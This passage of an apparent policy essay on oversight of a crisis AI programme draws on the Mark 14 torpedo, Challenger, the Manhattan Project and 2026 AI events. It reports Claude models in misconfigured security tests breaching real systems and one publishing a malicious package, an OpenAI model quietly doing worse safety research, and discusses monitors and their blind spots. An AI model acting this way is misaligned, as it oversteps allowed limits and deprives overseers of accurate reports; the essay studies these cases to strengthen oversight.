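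Top Gun gave pilots the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein recommend, but its instructors knew how the enemy flew, whereas nobody knows how a misaligned superintelligence would behave. An AI programme could still rehearse the parts it understands, such as disconnecting a data centre, reaching the people who must approve an action, and working when the usual communications may be compromised. If people under threat fall back on what they have practised most, rehearsing a halt as often as a launch would give them the habit of halting as well. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick, Turoff and colleagues, 2009) also recommends methods from aviation crew training, but it synthesises earlier work and does not measure how much these methods help.

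Rules agreed in advance have more evidence behind them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgement with a fixed formula. The formula did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight. Much of its advantage came from treating similar cases alike. An AI programme has too few past cases to build such a formula, but its leaders could still agree, while they are calm, how much risk to accept and which test results would make them wait. In Aschenbrenner's example, they would then have chosen a value for v before the bad news arrived.

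A rule may be wrong for a situation nobody foresaw, so someone must be able to override it. But frightened people may think every situation is an exception. One precaution is to make them write down what has changed since they agreed the rule.

The evidence on rest comes mainly from hospitals, and it is mixed. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported that junior doctors in intensive care made 36 per cent more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of at least 24 hours than on one with shorter shifts. A larger trial he led in six children's intensive care units, published in 2020, found that doctors made more serious errors on the shorter shifts, apparently because each had more patients to look after. Rotating staff so that they can rest therefore requires enough trained people, and a secretive programme that depends on a few leaders may not have them. Groves had run the Manhattan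 Project for more than two years before Stimson insisted that he take a deputy who could replace him.

Naps carry a risk for anyone on call. InterDynamics' *Focus on Fatigue* (2018), a newsletter on managing tiredness at work, warns that someone woken from a nap by an emergency may at first perform worse than if they had not slept at all. A second team that is already awake would avoid the problem.

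Assigning critics can improve a group's decisions. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students solve a management problem. Groups in which some members had to attack the others' proposal made better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to accept the result. Sincere disagreement may work better still. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who actually disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate.

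In Klein's "premortem", all the members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. Criticism takes less courage because it is part of the task. Kahneman and Klein note that people think of more objections when told that an outcome is certain, but they report no measurements of whether decisions improve.

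During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings so that they would speak more freely. The leader of an AI programme could easily do the same. Sincere critics are harder to find, because the people most likely to disagree with a secret programme are the least likely to join it. The programme would have to recruit some and clear them to see the evidence well before it needed their opinion.

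## How warnings reach the top and who can stop the work

A warning from inside a programme can stop the work only if someone notices a problem and reports it, a superior believes the report, and a person with stop authority, the recognised power to halt work, uses it. If each of these four steps works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the work stops for 41 per cent of problems (0.8⁴). A second, independent route for reports would raise the reporting step to 96 per cent but the overall rate only to 49 per cent, because the other three steps would still work 80 per cent of the time.

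### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which had three serious faults. Captains began reporting failures within weeks, but the Navy took about 21 months to find and fix all three.

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for the torpedo, and its station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed and tested it. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so engineers avoided tests that would destroy one. Its secret exploder was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and go off beneath the hull, where there was no armour. According to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, the Bureau tested the exploder with live shots only twice before the war, both times in 1926. One torpedo sank an old submarine, and the other passed underneath without exploding.

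The fleet did not know the exploder existed until 1941. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's own wartime history, concedes that secrecy "actually hid its defects from those who made the regulations". It also describes a warning the Bureau missed in 1938, when half of one destroyer command's torpedoes failed in an exercise off California. Many came up covered in mud from the seabed, 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than to the mud.

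The Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep, and Newport's instruments could not detect it. The torpedo's depth gear measured water pressure, but water flowing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure at some points on its skin. The gear therefore registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. The Naval Submarine League explains that Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure, at a point where the flow lowered it by almost the same amount. The two readings matched, so the engineers thought the depth was right. They also tested with practice heads that were lighter than real warheads.

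On 24 December 1941 the captain of the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes, the last four after textbook preparation, and none hit. Cox (2017) recounts in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Bureau of Ordnance first responded to such reports by blaming the captains. The Navy removed several from command for supposed incompetence or timidity. Few officers wanted to argue. One submarine commander, quoted by Defense Media Network, said naval officers had learned to treat the Bureau's word on weapons as infallible.

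Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific in 1942, ran his own torpedo test that June without the Bureau's approval, which the Naval Submarine League describes as a risk to his career. His men hung a large fishnet across a bay in Western Australia, and a submarine fired three torpedoes through it. Two set to run at 10 feet tore the net at 25 and 18 feet, and one set at zero went through at 11 feet, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*. The Bureau blamed his procedure, so he ran a second test. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau told the fleet that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep. By the time of Lockwood's first test, submarines had already fired more than 800 of the torpedoes, about a year's production.

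Newport had known part of this before the war. Its tests in October 1941 suggested a depth error of four feet, but the Bureau did not tell submarine commanders until the following spring. Correcting the depth revealed another fault, and fixing that revealed one more.

| Fault | What hid it | Evidence that exposed it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | Newport's depth recorder had the same error | Net tests, June 1942 | Captains set a shallower depth from August 1942 |
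| Magnetic exploder often went off too early | Torpedoes ran too deep to trigger it | Captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages | Admiral Nimitz ordered it disabled in June 1943 |
| Contact exploder often failed on a direct hit | The other two faults | Duds at sea and test shots at a cliff, summer 1943 | Lighter firing pin, autumn 1943 |

The dispute over the magnetic exploder made the evidence worse, because it led some captains to file false reports. Captains thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated at most 2 per cent. Through a periscope, an early explosion can look like a hit. Nearly all the captains who suspected the exploder asked to switch it off, and their superiors refused. Some switched it off anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each one.

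Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the exploder, kept it in use on the submarines he commanded in the Southwest Pacific for about six months after Nimitz's order.

The last fault became unmistakable in July 1943, when the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a huge Japanese tanker. The submarine's captain counted 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes produced explosions, and he brought his last torpedo home for examination. Lockwood's men fired others at a cliff in Hawaii and found that a perfect right-angle hit was the most likely to fail. The Mark 14 was so much faster than earlier torpedoes that the impact bent the pins guiding its firing mechanism.

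The Bureau had some reason for doubt. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their shots, while others in the same waters with the same equipment managed less than 10. A report in mid-1943 listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. The *New Perspective* article also defends the Bureau by citing the much better exploders it had by 1944 and 1945, but these are little evidence of how it treated warnings in 1942.

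Lockwood resolved the argument about whose reports to trust by using a test easy enough for anyone to repeat. In an AI programme, the teams working daily with a new model would need permission and computing power to run similar tests, because the evaluators who approved the model would be defending their own work.

### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, heard that the next morning's launch would be at about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would be stiff from the cold, seal too slowly and let hot gas escape. The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had the worst leak of soot past a ring.

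The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct what followed. NASA had called off a launch that day because of wind. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, said he was appalled. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy objected that such a rule might prevent a launch until April.

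Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against a launch until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend a launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

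The evidence that night was ambiguous. A flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, though less of it, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but Lund told the commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the rings would fail, so the launch went ahead.

Thiokol's managers had a veto in practice, because Hardy had said that he would not launch against the company's advice. The commission concluded that they gave it up under pressure from NASA, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol's senior vice president testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

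The people who could have overruled them never heard about the argument. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned the manager of the shuttle programme, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11.30 that night. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea and did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said that the matter belonged at his level and had been settled there. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, replied that if he had argued for two hours about whether an airliner's wing might fall off, he would at least tell the pilot.

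The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known. That testimony may reflect hindsight, but there is firmer evidence that senior officials lacked information. In July 1985, NASA formally restricted launches because of the O-rings. Mulloy then waived the restriction six times in a row, and neither Aldrich nor the launch director knew about the restriction or the waivers.

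An AI programme could require anyone who overrules a serious safety objection, or waives a safety condition, to send the original objection to the next level up. Under this rule, Mulloy could still have recommended a launch, but Aldrich would have seen what Thiokol's engineers had first advised.

### Disagreeing about the facts or about the purpose

Firing a torpedo through a fishnet could show whether it ran too deep. The best-known protests inside the Manhattan Project were harder to settle, because they were partly about what the bomb was for.

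The Franck Report of 11 June 1945 opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. James Franck took it to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Secretary of War Stimson falsely told Franck that Stimson was away, so Franck gave the report to an assistant. Compton attached a note criticising the group for ignoring the lives that using the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson ever saw the report. Its main writer, Eugene Rabinowitch, later said he had felt surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

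The panel of four physicists advising the Interim Committee considered the idea of a demonstration, but replied on 16 June that they could propose none likely to end the war. The committee agreed five days later, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website Atomic Archive.

Szilard's petition did worse, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. On 17 July, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first been told the detailed terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves, the main target of the complaint. Groves held it until August, when an assistant to Stimson filed it as secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. While Szilard was gathering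 support, Groves had written to Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against him, in a letter reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

Nobody could test beforehand whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, though that was a question of fact. Physicists had no special authority on whether an attack without warning was justified, which was a question of purpose. The four advisers acknowledged this in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (published by Dannen, 1995), claiming no "special competence" in the political and military problems. The Franck Report (1945) opens with a similar disclaimer.

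In the toy model of the delay, r (the danger from the programme's own system) is a question of fact, and v (how bad a safe Chinese victory would be) is a question of purpose. An engineer with evidence that r is higher than the leaders think should be able to halt the work while someone checks. An engineer who only sets v lower than the President does should get a hearing and an answer, and may resign, but should not be able to halt the work, because a programme could hardly operate if every employee could stop it over its purpose.

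Many protests combine moral or political objections with forecasts. The Franck Report's moral case rested partly on a forecast that other countries might have the bomb within ten years, and the Soviet Union had it in four. A leader who dismisses a dissenter as political may ignore a correct forecast.

### Getting the report to someone who will act

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams in a government AI project report at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI's rules called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If effective compute grew 64-fold, those rules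 would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively. During an intelligence explosion, that much growth might happen between two quarterly reports, so regular reports alone would not be enough.

She also wants teams to report a capability well before it is dangerous enough to require a pause. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team, so that no single manager could withhold one, as Reinartz and Mulloy did. The obvious weakness is that the list can include only dangers people have already thought of, and nobody at Oak Ridge in 1944 would have listed a tank of green water.

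For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. According to a 1979 account, any government official could write a message, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of other traffic. The State Department holds drills that aim for delivery in under ten minutes.

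Mulloy and Reinartz were already on the telephone to Aldrich, so a faster channel would not have saved Challenger. Sending the message to everyone at once would have helped more, because the managers in between would not have decided whether to pass it on. CRITIC still had one filter, as only the National Security Agency could transmit a message. An AI programme would need to ensure that whoever ran its version could not hold back a warning because it was unwelcome.

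Less urgent disagreements need a different channel. Several agencies let staff register dissent, but some promise only that leaders will hear about it. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, which must resolve the dispute. A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews the case. Dissenters can appeal, and those who want to stay anonymous can have a representative speak for them. A panel like this could have ordered a net test in January 1942.

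Dissenters may also need legal protection. The federal law for contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to show when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of frontier AI developers but uses nearly the same wording as the federal law.

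Decision gates address the problem that Lund could not overcome. At the gates controlled by Hastings-Woodhouse's binding board, work stops if the evidence is inconclusive. Reactor designers in the United States already have to meet a numerical version of this rule by showing that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a superintelligence, so the board would have to judge arguments instead. A gate also gives little protection if it is easy to waive, as Mulloy's six waivers showed.

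### False alarms

A project that encourages warnings will get many false ones. Suppose it runs 10,000 experiments, one of which would end in catastrophe, and its alarm catches 90 per cent of dangerous experiments but also flags 1 per cent of safe ones. The alarm will go off about 100 times, and fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. Staff may reasonably stop trusting it. If they ignore half the alarms, their chance of catching the dangerous experiment falls from 90 per cent to 45 per cent.

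Stopping briefly for every alarm could still be worthwhile. In the toy model's original example, a three-month wait raised the rival's chance of finishing first by 15 percentage points, or about a sixth of a point per day. For a leader who sets v at 0.5, each lost day is then as bad as about a 0.08 per cent chance of catastrophe. A one-day halt is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 1,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A three-month halt would need a chance of about 7 per cent.

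This is a reason to make short halts easy and long ones hard, as Hastings-Woodhouse's plan does. Under the plan, whoever stopped a training run would have about an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. A credible threat would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line pull a cord to stop it.

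### How a halt can go wrong

In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, one designated person would carry out every halt, whether a junior engineer or the President orders it. Senior staff would take turns in the post and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President could not use a remote switch, because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks. Everyone would know whom to call, but the programme would also need a deputy on duty, since otherwise no one could carry out a halt if the designated person were unreachable.

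A spy could use the same power to slow the project, and so could an employee who opposes its purpose and presents the objection as a safety concern. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but she regards an immediate halt as more cautious because nobody can rule out a loss of control within hours or minutes. Requiring senior approval to extend a halt beyond an hour limits the damage from any one halt. It does not prevent a string of short ones, so the programme should also require new evidence before anyone halts the same run again.

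Leaders can also abuse the power to halt work. A President could stop work at a company that had annoyed him and claim to be acting out of caution. This worry seems realistic, because Judge Lin ruled that one of the Pentagon's security designations of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. Such an order would be easier to challenge if it came with a written reason and someone outside the dispute reviewed it promptly.

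It is safer to keep work stopped until someone senior approves restarting it, because leaders are more likely to ignore a warning than to invent one. If work resumes automatically when nobody senior responds, a busy or frightened manager can end a halt by doing nothing. Engineers may also remove the signs of a problem without solving it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty fix for a model's bad behaviour can teach it to deceive its overseers, and everyone would then record the issue as resolved.

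### Who could stop a frontier developer in December 2026

The leaders of each company could stop its own training runs and releases, but they had fewer promises to keep than before. Anthropic's safety policy used to require the company to have certain safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic itself said an earlier version implied a commitment to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than the evidence that they were safe. The policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in April 2025.

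In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That promise doesn't apply when rivals are level, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts developers will take the fewest precautions.

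Anthropic's training delay that November shows that a company can stop without having promised to. But Amodei chose when the delay began and will decide when it ends. The old commitment would have applied even when stopping was inconvenient, although Anthropic's leaders removed it when they no longer agreed with it.

The US government could refuse to buy or use a model, but no federal law clearly let an official halt a private company's training run. The June executive order and the September accord both relied on companies volunteering. The European Commission had a stronger power because the EU's AI Act allows it to make a developer restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. That would not stop the developer from training the model elsewhere or using it internally.

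Under a 1980 Supreme Court ruling, American employees had the right to refuse work that they reasonably feared would kill or seriously injure them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this protects only the person who refuses, and everyone else can carry on working. The law Amodei wanted, which included a waiting period for new models, was still a proposal in December 2026.

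## Directing work that AI systems do faster than people can check

Groves's subordinates were people, so they worked at roughly the same speed as the people checking them. Much of an AI programme's workforce would be AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks largely on their own. None of the three historical programmes had anything like them. By Anthropic's count, the agents working inside the company made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or about 370 a second. At that rate, they would make more than 220,000 decisions in the ten minutes a CRITIC warning can take to reach the President.

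### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean research went eight times faster. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Anthropic thinks the figure overstates the gain, and that the median estimate among its staff was fourfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

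Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tracks how much of the research AI does and how well people oversee it. According to Lü's summary for the Chinese news site Yicai (吕, 2026), Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of the work, while a person sets a high-level goal, supervises and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's example, a data-processing job fails overnight and an engineer tells Claude to fix it. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the job and writes an explanation.

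Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, and Anthropic admits that the line between helping and leading is subjective. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028. That system was weakest at deciding what to work on and needed frequent human help with tasks longer than four hours.

Well before AI can work without help, it could be working faster than people can check. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One criticism was that the report missed the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI fully automates it. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent over the next six months makes that criticism look stronger.

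When Claude leads, it chooses its own method, as subordinates do under mission command. But Army officers spend years building the trust and shared understanding that mission command depends on.

### Watching 30,000 agents

About 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at any moment in August, handing tasks to each other and correcting each other's mistakes. They made a billion decisions that month, and checking each one for ten seconds would take about 17,000 people working full time.

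It uses software instead. One monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Yang (杨), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, points out that this is not an error rate, since the monitor may stop harmless actions and miss harmful ones. Another system looks back over the agents' conversations and flags about 100,000 a week. Further filtering and a first review reduce these to the 50 or so most serious, which go to people. Human reviewers therefore see about one flagged conversation in 2,000, chosen mostly by software.

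### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The American military had a similar problem in 2026, with lives at stake. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One reviewer checking 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each. If a proper check takes two hours, about 83 teams would have to be working at all times.

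This is too pessimistic about fixed targets, because much of the checking happens earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that such targets usually come from lists compiled over decades by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Military lawyers scrutinise the lists, and reviewers normally recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. With 48 hours, the twenty teams would have almost an hour per target.

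The speed came partly from the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets and weapons, and lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes there. The Pentagon gave Maven permanent status in March, and had no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians.

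### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children.

Torpey (2026) summarises the fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation, in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. American databases listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017 new walls and entrances had separated the school from the base next door, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

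Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. The pace of the attack left less time for extra checks. Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, so the single reviewer in the calculation above is plausible. None of the Pentagon's teams for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

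Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts instead. They said AI would probably not have made this error, since software can compare old and new satellite images or search the internet. The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because both begin with an outdated record that people failed to correct. They differ over whether Maven made those people less careful.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The feature has reportedly caught some anomalies, which supports Albergotti's view that software can catch such mistakes. Its addition also suggests that some users in February were relying on a check the system did not perform.

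Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest, while Albergotti describes it as summarising documents. Amodei said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets, and that a human made the final decisions. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting the blame. The retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

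We learn little from a human decision unless the person had the time and information to reject the recommendation. It is also hard to say whether Maven makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that it had reduced harm or improved accuracy. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his January memorandum, Hegseth asks officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects missions, but not to count mistakes.

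### How people weigh advice from machines

The users who expected Maven to flag old records may have made a well-known kind of mistake, which is to stop looking for problems yourself because a warning system is usually reliable. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce something important, the students who had it noticed only 59 per cent of the time, while those without it noticed the same events 97 per cent of the time.

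People can also trust machines too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The task's difficulty and the adviser's supposed competence also mattered. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study is weak evidence of how often an officer would go wrong. But it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officials too trusting.

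Language models can also produce false claims that sound certain. Torpey describes how American forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a special operations analyst used a chatbot whose output included a made-up cargo of nuclear weapon parts on board.

Several researchers have put language models into simulated crises. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts in a fictional conflict between the United States and China with those of models playing the same roles. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or sociopaths made little difference to its choices, so a model would be a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader might react.

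In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in almost all of the 21 games, and no model chose to surrender. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A programme might therefore get worse advice from a model under time pressure, which is when its tired leaders most want help. Both studies are weak evidence about real advice, since the models were playing a game, later models may behave differently, and no human leader had to decide whether to listen to them.

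### Subordinates that press on

Groves could learn which contractors and officers to trust, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives a reason for caution about AI subordinates. In four cases, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests got into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but the tests were misconfigured and connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository.

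Humans made the first mistake, and Anthropic found no sign in these cases that the models tried to hide anything. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Mission command depends on subordinates noticing when the situation differs from what their orders assumed, so a good officer who suspected that an exercise was using live targets would stop and ask.

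In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions would not detect poor work, because each step may look harmless. To find it, someone has to know how good the work should have been.

Both problems get worse as the number of agents grows. If a workforce makes a billion decisions a month, a fault that occurs once in ten million decisions will occur about 100 times a month. Agents that run on the same model also share its faults. If one of them misreads a situation, thousands of others may make the same mistake, whereas 30,000 people would make more varied ones.

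### Keeping people in charge

The least disruptive response is to require human approval only where the consequences are serious. An agent could fix a data job without asking, but would need permission to start a large training run, contact an outside system or change its own monitoring. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board of a government project to approve red lines of this kind, which limit how much authority AI systems can have. If one decision in 100,000 needed approval, a billion decisions a month would produce 10,000 requests. At an hour each, about 60 full-time reviewers could handle them.

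Someone has to recognise which decisions are serious, and that can be difficult. Choosing a target was always a serious decision, but at Minab the database made a school look like an ordinary military site. The Claude models were told that their actions would have no real effects. Many small steps can also add up to harm, even if none would need approval on its own. Limits therefore work best when they apply regardless of the agent's judgement or a database entry. For example, a firewall can require human permission for every outside connection, whether or not the agent treats the connection as real.

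A programme could also add human oversight as the work accelerates. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of AI that makes research 30 times faster, which could require at least 30 times as many hours of review. If a project's 500 researchers spent a tenth of their time checking work, that would equal 50 full-time reviewers. After the acceleration it would need 1,500, three times its whole staff. Few people have the expertise, and a secret programme would have to vet all of them. Money for computing is less of an obstacle. In one week of July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work of all kinds, so that share has room to grow.

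Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the project should put a hard limit on how much its own models can speed up research. This is the most direct way to keep the work at a pace people can check, but a rival without such a limit may catch up. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can measure the speed-up well. For Anthropic in 2026, the available figures were eightfold for code, fourfold in the staff's estimate and somewhere above twofold in Kwa's, so the company might have been well over a threefold limit or still under it.

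In some cases, slowing down would sacrifice much less than it seems. The building at Minab could not move, and a few more days of checking would probably have done little harm to the campaign. Speed also gained the United States less than its leaders expected. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, and the war was still going on in late November. A rule that ties approval speed to how soon the opportunity will disappear would keep approval fast for a moving missile launcher and slow it for a building.

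The remaining option is to let AI check AI, as Anthropic and Palantir already do. Only this option can keep up without slowing the work, but the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agents. Suppose that agents make a billion decisions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that an AI reviewer normally catches 95 per cent of harmful decisions. If its mistakes are independent of the agents', 50 harmful decisions get through. But if half of the 1,000 come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it misses all 500 of those and 25 of the rest, so 525 get through. Using a different company's model as the reviewer would help, though models trained on similar data may still share some mistakes. People may also stop checking the work themselves, as Skitka's students did.

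We think a programme would need approval limits for the most serious actions and AI review for nearly everything else, and should slow down wherever it can't show that the review works. It could test the review by planting known errors among the agents' decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would be a low-effort equivalent of Lockwood's fishnet, although a model that recognises planted errors could do better on them than on real ones. Before the war, for example, Central Command could have listed an obvious school as a barracks and checked whether any person or program flagged the error.

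## Who answers for decisions, during the emergency and after it

Almost nine months after the strike on the school at Minab, nobody had publicly answered for it.

Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, letting someone else review it, or bearing the consequences if it was wrong. A person may do one of these without the others: a general can explain a decision to the press while refusing to show anyone the evidence, and a minister can resign over a decision that nobody examines. This separation is greater with AI agents, which can produce an explanation for anything they do, even if it may not be the real cause, but have no careers to lose. A programme that delegates most of its decisions to agents therefore has to name in advance the people who will bear the consequences if something goes wrong.

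### What having to justify a decision does to it

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that whether people decide better when they must justify themselves depends on whom they answer to, for what, and when they find out. If people know what their audience thinks, they tend to adopt its view, which saves them the trouble of working out their own. If they have already committed themselves, they look for reasons why they were right. They become more self-critical mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, is interested in how they reached the decision, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

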